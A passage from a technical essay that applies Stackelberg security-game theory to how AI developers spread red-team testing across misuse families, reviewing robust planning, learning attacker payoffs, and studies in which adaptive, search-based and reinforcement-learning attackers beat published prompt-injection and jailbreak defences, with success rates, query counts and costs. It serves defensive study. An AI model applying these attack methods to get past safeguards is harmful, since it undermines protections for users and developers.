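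The algorithm picks a target loss and checks whether the developer has enough coverage to guarantee it. Each family must meet one of two conditions. Either the developer covers it well enough that an attack there causes no more than the target loss, or the attacker always expects to gain more by attacking another family. The second condition depends on R, the highest of the families' lowest possible expected gains, because the attacker can always be sure of getting at least that much. An attacker will never choose a family whose highest possible expected gain is below R. The algorithm tries each family in turn as the one that sets R and adds up the least coverage the others need to meet one of the conditions.

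In the example, to meet a target loss of 1.5, the developer needs coverage of 0.5 on hacking, which leaves hacking worth at least 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the attacker. Keeping fraud worth no more than that, even if its gain is 3.5, takes coverage of 0.29. Drugs require no coverage because they are worth at most 2. The total is 0.79, so the target is achievable. For a target of 1.2, hacking requires coverage of 0.6 and is worth at least 2, so fraud requires 0.43. The total of 1.03 is over budget, and letting fraud or drugs set R takes even more coverage. Further halving narrows the lowest achievable target to about 1.235, just below the loss of 1.26 from the rounded plan.

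As the ranges for the attacker's gains widen, the plan moves closer to the one based on the developer's own losses. The table shows the plan with the best worst-case result when every estimated gain could be off by the same percentage in either direction. The table ignores the tiny extra shift needed to break exact ties.

| Possible error in each gain | Coverage of hacking, fraud, drugs | Worst-case loss |
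|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.61, 0.36, 0.04 | 1.18 |
| 25% | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 0.37, 0.58, 0.05 | 1.89 |
| 60% or more | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 2.00 |

Even poor estimates of the attacker's gains can help. A developer that knows each gain to within 25% can guarantee a loss of at most 1.5 instead of 2. But the guarantee depends on the ranges being right. If a true gain lies outside its range, the attacker can switch to fraud, and the loss under the 25% plan would be 3.6.

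The same search should also work when testers have different skills, provided they can leave families out. Each step only requires checking whether some lottery can achieve a given list of coverages, and by Xu's theorem this check is easy whenever the best-response problem is easy. When overlapping suites make the best-response problem hard, an approximate check might leave a family with slightly too little coverage, making it a possible target again.

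In Kiekintveld and colleagues' tests, the algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time a standard exact solver took for 300 targets. Planning for a range of attacker payoffs slightly lowered the defender's payoff when the estimates were exactly right, but it guaranteed the defender a good payoff when the ranges were small.

They also tested the case where the defender knows how likely each payoff is. They replaced each probability distribution with a range centred on its average, solved that simpler game and evaluated the plan against 100,000 sampled attackers. With uniform distributions, this did better and ran faster than the best earlier methods. With bell-shaped distributions, it did slightly worse than a method that plans against thousands of sampled attackers. The comparison somewhat favours the range method, because the researchers chose the best of eight range widths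 for each setting. Treating the average payoffs as exact, as a developer would by averaging expert estimates and solving the resulting game, did poorly in every setting.

### Attackers who choose nearly the best family

Using ranges allows for the developer's ignorance but still requires assuming that attackers choose perfectly. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, also drop that assumption. Their follower may choose any response within δ of the best one, and the leader plans for the one that hurts the leader most. This applies whether the leader misjudged the payoffs or the follower misread the leader's strategy or made a mistake. For instance, if the developer's estimate of each expected gain is off by at most 0.15, the family the attacker actually prefers will look at most 0.3 worse than the family the developer estimates to be best for the attacker.

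How much this robustness costs depends on how firmly the leader can steer the follower. Gan and colleagues define the inducibility gap, Δ, as the largest margin by which the leader can make any response it chooses better than all the others. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that for δ smaller than Δ,

robust value ≥ Stackelberg value − δ/Δ.

The robust value also never falls below the minimax value. In the proof, the leader follows its best commitment with probability 1 − δ/Δ and, with probability δ/Δ, a plan that makes the desired response as attractive as possible.

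In the example, the developer wants attackers to choose hacking, and can make it most attractive by leaving it uncovered and putting coverage of 0.6 on fraud and 0.4 on drugs. Hacking is then worth 6 to the attacker and the others 1.2 each, a margin of 4.8. The definition uses the smallest such margin over all families, which is zero here because drugs can at best tie, but the proof needs only the margin for hacking. To allow for δ = 0.3, the developer follows this plan 1/16 of the time and its best commitment the rest. Coverage is then 0.625 on hacking, 0.35 on fraud and 0.025 on drugs. Hacking is worth 2.25 to the attacker and the others 1.95 each, so the attacker still chooses hacking, and the developer loses 1.125 instead of 1.

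That is a small sacrifice for removing the risk of losing 4. Gan and colleagues also show that neither simpler plan is a safe substitute. In one of their games, the ordinary Stackelberg strategy and the minimax strategy both fall short of the robust value by at least a quarter of the payoff scale.

Finding the best robust plan is harder than finding the ordinary commitment. In general games with n possible responses, getting within 1/(2n) of the robust value is NP-hard. Gan and colleagues give an approximation scheme that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Security games are again easier. Kiekintveld and colleagues note that BRASS, an earlier security game model that allows for nearly optimal attackers, is a special case of their range model. Their fast algorithm therefore handles such attackers too, at least when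 each tester covers one family.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that a similar shift can give a near-optimal commitment from estimated payoffs. Let ε bound the total error in the estimates, excluding errors that do not affect the follower's choices, and let σ be the inducibility gap in the estimated game. If σ is more than 5ε, the shifted plan comes within 6ε/(σ − 2ε) of the best commitment in the real game. With a gap of 0.2, this bound is about 3% of the payoff scale for an error of 0.001, but a third of the scale for an error of 0.01, which is too much to be useful. The bound is a worst case, but it shows how accurate the estimates have to be when attackers are hard to steer.

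Wu and colleagues also give an example of the danger in assuming perfect rationality. Whatever the leader does, the follower gains 1 from one response and 0.9 from the other. If the follower always chooses the better response, the leader should pick the first of two strategies, which gives it 1.1 rather than 0.9. But if the follower chooses the other response, the leader loses 99 with the first strategy and gains 100 with the second. If that happens just 1% of the time, the leader's average payoff is about 0.1 from the first strategy and 1.9 from the second. A developer should therefore check how much harm unlikely attacks would do before relying on attackers to avoid them.

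In some games, the leader cannot secure the response it wants by moving its commitment slightly. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* showed this for fixed schedules. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) finds the same problem when players care about risk as well as average payoff. An equilibrium with favourable tie-breaking always exists in its games, but sometimes no nearby commitment makes the favourable response the follower's only best choice. Jailbreakers who worry about losing their accounts may well be risk-averse, so a developer should not assume that a small shift will always work.

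All these methods assume one defender with one worst case. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) argues that worst-case planning does not carry over well to several defenders, because they do not share a single worst case. If safeguards at one AI company drive attackers to another company's model, the first company benefits at the second's expense. A loss bound for one developer is therefore a poor guide to the total harm from jailbreaks.

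### What a loss bound still depends on

A plan based on the developer's own losses avoids guessing what attackers want, but it requires correct estimates of those losses. Moderate errors in the estimates raise the guaranteed loss only moderately. In the example, it rises from 2 to at most 2.5 if no true loss is more than 25% above its estimate. A change in the attacker's choice cannot cause a sudden jump like the one from 1 to 4, because the bound already covers every choice.

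Omitting a family can do much more damage. Suppose the developer has overlooked a fourth kind of misuse, such as help with surveillance, where an uncovered attack costs 5. The developer's plan gives surveillance no coverage, so the worst loss is really 5 instead of 2. If the list had included surveillance, the developer could have kept the loss on every family to at most 2.86 by covering surveillance with probability 0.43, fraud with 0.52 and hacking with 0.05. Neither the minimax program nor the simulated attacker can correct the omission, because both use only the families on the list.

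The coverage figures also have to reflect actual protection. If testers cover fraud two-thirds of the time but their repairs stop only half of the attacks, the effective coverage is one-third and an attack on fraud causes a loss of 4. The Stackelberg plan has the same loss when the attacker breaks the tie against the developer. A developer with little information about attackers may therefore gain more from checking its repairs and looking for missing attack families than from refining its estimates of attackers' payoffs.

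A developer with better information can combine the two goals by minimising its loss against the attacker it expects while capping the loss from any attack. In the example, with a cap of 3, the best plan divides coverage equally between hacking and fraud. The developer then loses 1.5 if its estimates are right and at most 3 if they are completely wrong. The cap adds one linear constraint per family to each program, so when each tester covers one family, the problem is no harder to solve than it was without the cap.

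## Learning the attacker's payoffs from its attacks

A developer that doesn't know what attackers gain can try to infer it from their choice of attacks. It commits to a plan, watches which family the attacker chooses, adjusts the plan and watches again. Researchers call each round a query and judge a learning method mainly by how many queries it needs.

In the previous section's example, the attacker gains 6 from hacking, 3 from fraud and 2 from drugs, and the developer loses 3, 6 and 2 respectively. Suppose the developer knows its own losses but not the attacker's gains. It divides its one tester between hacking and fraud and looks for the split at which the attacker switches from one to the other. Each query halves the range in which that split can lie.

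| Query | Coverage of hacking, fraud | Attacker's choice | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | Hacking | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.750, 0.250 | Fraud | 4.50 |
| 3 | 0.625, 0.375 | Hacking | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.688, 0.312 | Fraud | 4.13 |
| 5 | 0.656, 0.344 | Hacking | 1.03 |

The attacker's switch between hacking and fraud must happen when hacking's coverage is between 0.656 and 0.688. Hacking and fraud are worth the same to the attacker at that point, so the gain from hacking must be between 1.9 and 2.2 times the gain from fraud. The developer needs only this ratio, because doubling every gain would not change any of the attacker's choices. The developer can now keep hacking's coverage at 0.656 and lose 1.03 a round, close to the best possible loss of 1.

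The developer loses 12.3 in total over the five queries, compared with 10 if it had used the plan based on its own losses. It then loses almost 1 less in every later round, so it makes up the extra loss within three more rounds. This assumes that the attacker always makes its best choice for the current round, that the attacker's gains stay the same, and that the developer sees every attack.

### Mapping the attacker's responses

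Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala turned this kind of search into a general algorithm in 2009. With more than two options to mix, the leader's possible commitments fill a space of several dimensions. Each of the follower's responses is best in one region of that space, and the regions have flat boundaries. The algorithm maps them in five steps:

1. Query random commitments until at least one falls in each region.
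2. Keep an overestimate of each region, starting with the whole space.
3. Query a commitment where two overestimates overlap. Then search by halving between that commitment and a known point in a different region, until the search reaches a boundary.
4. Repeat the halving search in several directions close to that point, to find enough other points to fix the position of the boundary.
5. Shrink the overestimates to fit the new boundary, and return to step 3 until none overlap.

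The leader can then solve one linear program per region, as it would if it had known the payoffs from the start.

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, give the number of queries, up to a constant factor, as

(1/V) n log n + m n² L.

Here m and n are the numbers of actions available to the leader and the follower, L is the number of bits in each payoff, and V is the share of the space that the smallest region fills. The first term comes from the random search and the second from locating the boundaries. With three actions each, ten-bit payoffs and a smallest region that fills a thousandth of the space, the terms are about 3,300 and 270. A region can be far smaller, and random search could then take too long for any developer to use.

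The algorithm is poorly suited to security games because each of the leader's actions is a complete allocation. With ten interchangeable testers and 30 families, there are about 30 million allocations, so the second term is about 270 billion.

### Fewer queries in security games

The attacker's choice depends only on how well the developer covers each family, so the algorithm in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) searches over coverage probabilities, which are 30 numbers instead of 30 million. It starts with the one family it has seen the attacker choose. It looks for the best plan assuming that the attacker will choose only among families seen so far, and leaves the others almost uncovered. If an attack lands on a new family, the algorithm adds that family and starts again. If none does, it can safely ignore the rest, because there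 is no benefit in covering a family that the attacker doesn't choose even when it is almost uncovered.

The algorithm needs at most a constant times n^6.5 × (log(n/εδ) + L) queries to come within ε of the best commitment with probability 1 − δ. The proof assumes that if the developer can make a family the attacker's best choice at all, it can do so with a small margin. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, if the attacker would choose the only harmless family under just one exact plan, no search could be expected to find that plan.

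Peng and colleagues reduce the bound to about n³L, which for 30 families is smaller by a factor of roughly 150,000. They save most of the queries by checking each region with a single well-chosen plan. To check fraud's region, for example, the developer covers fraud as heavily as its current overestimate of that region allows and leaves uncovered every family it has not yet seen attacked. If the attacker still chooses fraud when fraud is least attractive and the unseen families are most attractive, it will choose fraud everywhere in the region. If it chooses something else, the developer has discovered a new family.

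General games have no such shortcut. Peng and colleagues construct games in which one response is best only in a tiny region. That region could lie in any of a huge number of separate places (184,756 with 20 leader actions), and the leader has to check them all.

*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) describes mistakes in Peng and colleagues' algorithm for general games. The algorithm assumes that the follower breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm needs. Even when all its assumptions hold, it can fail because the halving search can end at the edge of the whole space instead of at a boundary between regions. It may also need exponentially many queries if it starts extremely close to a boundary. Bacchiocchi and colleagues fix these problems by querying points just inside a region instead of at its corners and by limiting the precision of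 the commitments. The version for security games uses the same boundary search, so the n³L bound may need a similar repair.

Even n³L comes to 270,000 queries for 30 families and ten-bit payoffs, leaving out the constant. A simpler search is enough if the testers are interchangeable, each covers one family, and a covered attack gains the attacker nothing. The developer raises coverage on whichever family the attacker chooses until the attacker switches to another, which reveals the ratio of the attacker's gains from the two. The developer then raises coverage on both, keeping them equally attractive, until the attacker switches to a third, and continues this way until it runs out of testers. At ten queries for each switch, 30 families take at most 290 queries.

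### Attackers who change from round to round

These methods assume that the same attacker responds to every query, but a developer is more likely to face a ransomware gang one week and a fraudster the next. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who faces a sequence of attackers drawn from k known types, in an order the defender cannot predict. The paper measures the defender's regret, which is the difference between its total payoff and that of the best single plan it could have chosen knowing the sequence in advance.

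The comparison accounts for how each attacker would have responded to the other plan, so a plan gets no credit for blocking attacks that would have moved elsewhere.

Balcan and colleagues prove two bounds for T rounds and n targets, each up to a constant factor:

| What the defender learns after each attack | Regret over T rounds |
|---|---|
| The attacker's type | √(T n² k log(nk)) |
| Only which target the attacker chose | T^(2/3) n k log^(1/3)(nk) |

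Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but it can shrink very slowly. With 16 families, three types and payoffs between −1 and 1, and again leaving out the constants, the first bound falls to 0.1 per round after about 300,000 rounds and the second after about 430 million. The algorithms may do much better than these worst cases, but the bounds guarantee very little for a developer that changes its plan once a week.

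The first algorithm divides the possible plans into regions in which every type's response stays the same. The defender's total payoff is linear within each region, so the defender only has to consider the corners. It can choose among them with multiplicative weights, the method used earlier to simulate an attacker. When the defender sees only which target was attacked, it sets aside a few rounds in each block of time to try k carefully chosen plans. It uses the responses to estimate how common each type is, and from that how well each corner would have done.

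The number of corners can be enormous. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) instead adds random perturbations to the record of past attackers and solves a mixed-integer program to find the best plan.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the second bound's dependence on time to √T and proves that no algorithm can do better. The model allows several attackers in a round, each striking a different number of targets. The defender needs to see only its own total payoff, but it still has to know the payoffs of every attacker type it might face.

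That requirement is hard to drop. Balcan and colleagues show that if attackers can be of any type, then for every T there is a game in which any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T, even if the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards. In *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*, Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings prove a performance guarantee for a defender who knows neither the payoffs nor how attackers behave. Given the lower bound, their guarantee must use a different model or compare the defender against a weaker benchmark.

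### Attackers who mislead the developer

An attacker who expects the developer to learn from its choices may choose differently. In the example, it could act as if it gained 3 from hacking, 6 from fraud and 2 from drugs, which are the developer's own losses. When hacking and fraud each had coverage of 1/2, it would attack fraud for an expected gain of 1.5, even though hacking would bring it 3. The developer would conclude that the game was zero-sum and set coverage to 1/3 for hacking and 2/3 for fraud. The attacker could then attack hacking without revealing its true payoffs, because an attacker with the imitated payoffs would gain the same from all three families. It would gain 4 a round instead of 2, and the developer would lose 2 instead of 1.

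Game theorists call this imitative deception. Here it removes everything the developer hoped to gain by learning but does no further damage, because the developer ends up with the plan based on its own losses. Other pretences could do more damage. An attacker that pretended to care only about hacking could persuade the developer to assign its only tester to hacking full time, then switch to fraud and cause a loss of 6. A cap on the loss from any one family, like the one at the end of the previous section, limits this risk.

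*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies followers who accept a worse result now to mislead the leader and gain more later. It reduces the problem to one with short-sighted followers whose responses are slightly unreliable, so the leader needs a learning method that tolerates errors.

A developer can make deception less attractive by reacting slowly. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker values each round's payoff at 90% of the one before, perhaps because its account could be banned at any time. If the developer waits D rounds before acting on what it sees, the attacker can gain at most 0.9^D/(1 − 0.9) by misleading it. A delay of about 50 rounds reduces this limit to 0.05, so the attacker will never choose a family that is more than 0.05 worse than its best one. The robust plans of Gan and colleagues, described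 earlier, can allow for errors of that size. If the attacker values each round at 99% of the last, the delay must be about 750 rounds, and a developer that reacts this slowly will also be slow to respond to real changes.

Having many attackers may better protect the developer from deception. When thousands of unconnected people attack a model, each has little influence on what the developer learns, and anyone who tried to deceive it would bear the whole burden while others got most of the benefit. The risk is greater when one organised group makes most of the attacks on a family, as might happen with biological weapons.

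### Attackers who make mistakes

Attackers also choose worse targets by accident. The Coast Guard's PROTECT system modeled these mistakes with quantal response. The probability of attacking family i is proportional to e^(λu_i), where u_i is the attacker's expected gain and a higher λ means fewer mistakes.

These mistakes make learning easier. With coverage of 1/2 on both hacking and fraud, a perfectly rational attacker always chooses hacking, so the developer learns only that hacking is worth the most. With λ = 1, attackers choose hacking 63% of the time, drugs 23% and fraud 14%. The logarithm of the ratio of hacking to fraud attacks is 1.5, which equals the difference between their expected gains of 3 and 1.5. The developer can therefore use a single plan to learn how the families compare as well as which is best. After 100 attacks, the 95% range for that difference is about 0.9 to 2.1,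 and narrowing it to 1.3 to 1.7 takes about 1,000 attacks.

Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with m actions can recover the follower's payoffs from its responses to m commitments, regardless of how many actions the follower has, if the leader sees the probability of each response. If the leader sees only individual choices, it needs more observations, but the increase is logarithmic in the size of the game instead of exponential. For security games, Peng and colleagues cite a 2016 result that three sufficiently different plans are enough, given a polynomial number of responses.

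The developer still has to choose the right model of the attacker's mistakes. One version of quantal response replaces the expected gain with a weighted sum of the target's coverage, the attacker's payoff if the target is covered, and the attacker's payoff if it is not. Researchers have estimated these weights for wildlife protection, where poachers strike often enough to provide data. But *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models for ignoring how attackers adapt after their past attacks succeed or fail. A jailbreaker who gets through once will probably return to the same family even if another has become slightly more attractive.

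Moderate errors in the attacker's choices may not change the defender's results much. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) calculates the defender's payoff in a network game with eight nodes as λ varies. The payoff is −48.9 against a perfectly rational attacker, −51.2 when λ is 0.5 and −47.3 when λ is 0.1, so a less rational attacker can be either better or worse for the defender. A random defence does much worse, at −87. These figures assume the defender has planned for the right value of λ.

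### Attackers that run a learning algorithm

An automated attacker may choose its targets with a learning algorithm. If it uses a no-regret algorithm, such as multiplicative weights, its average payoff eventually comes close to what it would have got by always attacking the single target that was best in hindsight.

A developer that knew the attacker's algorithm could exploit it. Suppose the attacker in the example always chooses the family that would have given it the highest total payoff so far. For ten rounds, the developer leaves hacking open and covers fraud. The total payoffs are then 60 for hacking, 20 for drugs and 0 for fraud. The developer then moves its tester to hacking. The attacker keeps choosing hacking for another 20 rounds, gaining nothing, until the other families' totals catch up. The developer loses 3 in each of the first ten rounds and nothing in the next 20, an average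 loss of 1 per round.

The best fixed commitment gives the same average here. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) that in some other games, steering the learner gives a higher average than playing any fixed commitment every round. But Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved in 2025 that planning a near-optimal sequence against multiplicative weights is NP-hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend this to a wide class of learners that rarely choose an action whose total payoff has fallen well behind. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence, even if the planner knows every payoff and the learner's exact rule and may use mixed strategies.

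Their proof builds a game from a network of linked points. For each point, the leader can spend some rounds making one of the learner's actions attractive and then collect a reward while the learner keeps choosing it. If the leader does this for two linked points, another action becomes attractive and the learner switches to it. To earn the most, the leader must find a large set of points with no links between them, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

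Zero-sum games are much easier because the leader can best-respond each round to the learner's current probabilities and always earn at least the minimax value. No other sequence of actions can beat this strategy's total payoff by more than the learner's regret, which becomes negligible when averaged over many rounds.

The hardness result is a worst case with exact payoffs, in games that grow with the number of rounds. Whether small random errors in the payoffs would make planning easier is an open question. The learner in the model also has more information than a real jailbreaker, because it knows the payoff it would have received from every family, including those it didn't attack. In any case, steering is dangerous for a developer. In the example, it leaves fraud completely open for 20 rounds, and a second attacker who didn't follow the same rule could cause a loss of 6 in each round.

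### The cost of a query in AI testing

In AI testing, a query is a period in which real people attack a real model. Blum and colleagues consider this kind of learning questionable against terrorists but reasonable against smugglers. By the same reasoning, a developer might experiment with its coverage of phishing but should not experiment with its coverage of biological weapons.

In *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018) describe a game in which one query would reveal the attacker's type but the defender shouldn't make it. For example, suppose an uncovered attack costs the developer 1,000 in biology and 1 in fraud. Half of the possible attackers gain 2 from biology and 1 from fraud, and the other half gain 1 from each. With coverage of 3/5 on biology and 2/5 on fraud, the first type attacks biology and the second attacks fraud, so one week's attack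 would reveal the type, but the expected loss that week is about 200. If the developer instead keeps biology's coverage just above 2/3 and puts the rest on fraud, both types attack fraud, and the expected loss is about 35 over a year.

New releases also limit how long the answers stay useful, because a new model can change what attackers gain from each family. Fable 5.2 was released about ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. At one query a week, the developer in the opening example, with only three families, would lose 17.4 over ten weeks, only a little less than the 20 it would lose under the plan based on its own losses. At that rate, the 290-query search for 30 families would take more than five years. Queries also can't be much shorter than a week if attackers need that long to notice a change in coverage, because until then they are still responding to the old plan.

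Unseen attacks are a more basic problem. The algorithms for security games leave a family open and treat the absence of attacks as evidence that nobody wants to attack it. In AI testing, an open family is often one that nobody is monitoring, so successful attacks there may leave no trace that the developer recognises. Reviewing a small random sample of all traffic would help, because it gives the developer some chance of finding attacks in every family, whatever the current plan. Developers can also keep logs and search them again when they have better classifiers. Bug bounties are a poor substitute because the prizes determine what participants attack.

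A developer can observe more than one attacker choice per plan, because a single week can bring hundreds of attacks. Assuming quantal response, it could use those choices to estimate a range for each gain, plan for the worst case within those ranges, and widen the ranges after every release. It could collect this evidence without deliberately weakening its coverage of any family.

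## When the attacker is a trained model

The attacker in a security game learns the defender's strategy, works out which family offers the highest gain and attacks it once. Automated attackers instead use a language model to write an attack, score the target's response and revise the attack, often hundreds of times. Some also train the attacking model on these scores. Researchers tested several of these systems in 2025 and 2026 and ran large contests with human attackers. The results support some of the theory's assumptions and undermine others.

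### Defences that fail once the attacker has studied them

The assumption that the attacker moves second is well supported. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually against fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated ones. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

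Some of these defences aim to stop jailbreaks, and others aim to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Much of the recent evidence comes from prompt injection. The victim is different, but the attacker searches for a working attack in much the same way.

Nasr and colleagues trained one attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It had five tries per session, 32 sessions per task, and access to the published description of the defence. Another attacker used a language model to revise its most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with a fixed attack, both against agents built on two models.

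| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
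| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so a developer relying on it would have seen no reason to test further. When the search succeeded, it was usually quick, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success across these combinations. Some defences lowered the success rate, but PIGuard, the strongest on Gemini, also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

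Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. On a third model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full details. A developer should therefore assume that attackers will learn about its safeguards. But these attackers respond to the safeguards, not to the probabilities of a testing lottery. They resemble the attacker who sees the result of the draw, and randomising before release does not help against that attacker.

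The theory also assumes that the attacker always finds its best option. To compare people with the automated search, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both faced, while the search succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Individual attackers therefore often miss attacks that work, but a crowd comes close to the theory's perfect attacker. The comparison favours people somewhat, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. The search also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one using a late-2026 model would probably find more.

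### One technique, many families

The assumption that an attacker strikes only one family fits much less well. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a spring 2025 competition with $171,800 in prizes, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. They report that over 62,000 attempts succeeded and that every model failed in every kind of scenario tested. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and they made nearly 600 attempts each on average. Of the 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

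Any plan to steer the attacker works less well when the attacker tries many families. In the earlier example with unknown payoffs, the developer loses 3 from hacking, 6 from fraud and 2 from drugs. Its best commitment makes hacking just attractive enough that the attacker avoids fraud. If the attacker tries all three, the developer loses 7 in total under this plan, but would lose only 5 by testing fraud every time.

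The same technique can also work across many families. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that tests each harm domain separately could repair the same weakness many times without noticing the connection. A test suite built around the technique would cover all those domains at once.

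These suites overlap, so choosing among them is the coverage problem that is NP-hard in general, but there may be few enough techniques to solve it exactly. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attempts into 27 strategies, and a computer can check all of the roughly 2.2 million ways to choose eight of them to test. The developer would first have to measure where each strategy works. Agents that use software tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer screen were vulnerable to different strategies, and only one strategy was among the three most successful for more than one type of agent.

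### Success rises with the number of attempts

In the basic model, a family is either covered or open, but the competitions suggest that protection is a matter of degree and depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Zou and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their competition and reran them on 19 models. A single query caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and after ten queries the rate was close to 100% for most models. A beginner without these proven attacks would need more attempts.

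In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the number of successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But the attack success rate against a model varied by scenario. About 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 produced at least one success in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If every scenario had the same 0.5% success rate and an equal share of the attempts, about 30 would have had at least one success. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others or received fewer attempts. More attempts also do not always help a single automated run. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, though they expected that restarting it several times would raise its success rate.

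A developer should therefore state coverage against a specific number of attempts. Suppose a repair lowers an attack's per-attempt success rate from 10% to 0.1%. A single attempt is now a hundred times less likely to work, but an attacker who makes 5,000 independent attempts still has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer stops them first.

Another way to measure protection is by what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, and spending up to an estimated $14,000 produced no universal jailbreak of either. An attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. These results fit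 Majumdar and Chavan's investment game, in which enough protection makes an attack not worth its cost, better than a game in which families are either covered or open.

New techniques can lower that cost suddenly. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developing an attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries and $330, and one on GPT-5's input classifier took 800,000 queries and $210. These figures cover particular classifiers, so they aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's estimates for whole models. The queries also trigger many flags, so a developer that looks for patterns across requests has a good chance of noticing such an attack. A developer that judges each request separately may block thousands of attempts without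 detecting the campaign.

### Whether attackers move to weaker families

Security games assume that attackers switch to another family when the developer protects the first. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a difference in effort that gives them reason to switch. AISI's testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI also found that the expert time needed for a biological misuse jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies attributes such improvements to investment in safeguards, not to the models becoming more capable. Developers have therefore already chosen to protect some families far more than others.

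The attack route matters as well. In Zou and colleagues' competition, indirect attacks, which reach the model through outside material such as documents, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7%. A developer that defended only against chat attacks would leave the easier route open.

How many attackers switch targets depends on what they want. Someone who wants money may switch from ransomware to fraud, but someone who wants a biological weapon gains nothing from an easier jailbreak for phishing and may look for another company's model instead. Davies reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

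A security game can include another company's model as one more option for the attacker. In the first worked example, uncovered attacks on hacking, fraud and drugs are worth 6, 3 and 2 to the attacker. If attacking a rival's model has an expected gain of 2.5, the developer can make all its own families less attractive with coverage of just over 0.58 on hacking and 0.17 on fraud, or about three-quarters of a tester in total. The developer's loss then falls to zero, but only because the attack moves to the rival's model.

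There is little direct evidence about how attackers move between families. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers a fixed task for each defence, so the attackers could change technique but not target. People in the two competitions could change targets, but the organisers don't report strengthening some scenarios and tracking where the attempts went next. A developer could test this by letting an automated attacker choose among several families, repairing the one it attacks most and recording its later choices.

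A trained attacker might be slow to switch from one family of attacks to another. In Nasr and colleagues' test against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores stayed low until it found a few partly successful attacks, and then rose quickly. An attacker that has learned to concentrate on one family could similarly take a while to discover that another has become easier. Until it did, the developer would overestimate how much its repair had helped.

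### Families on nobody's list

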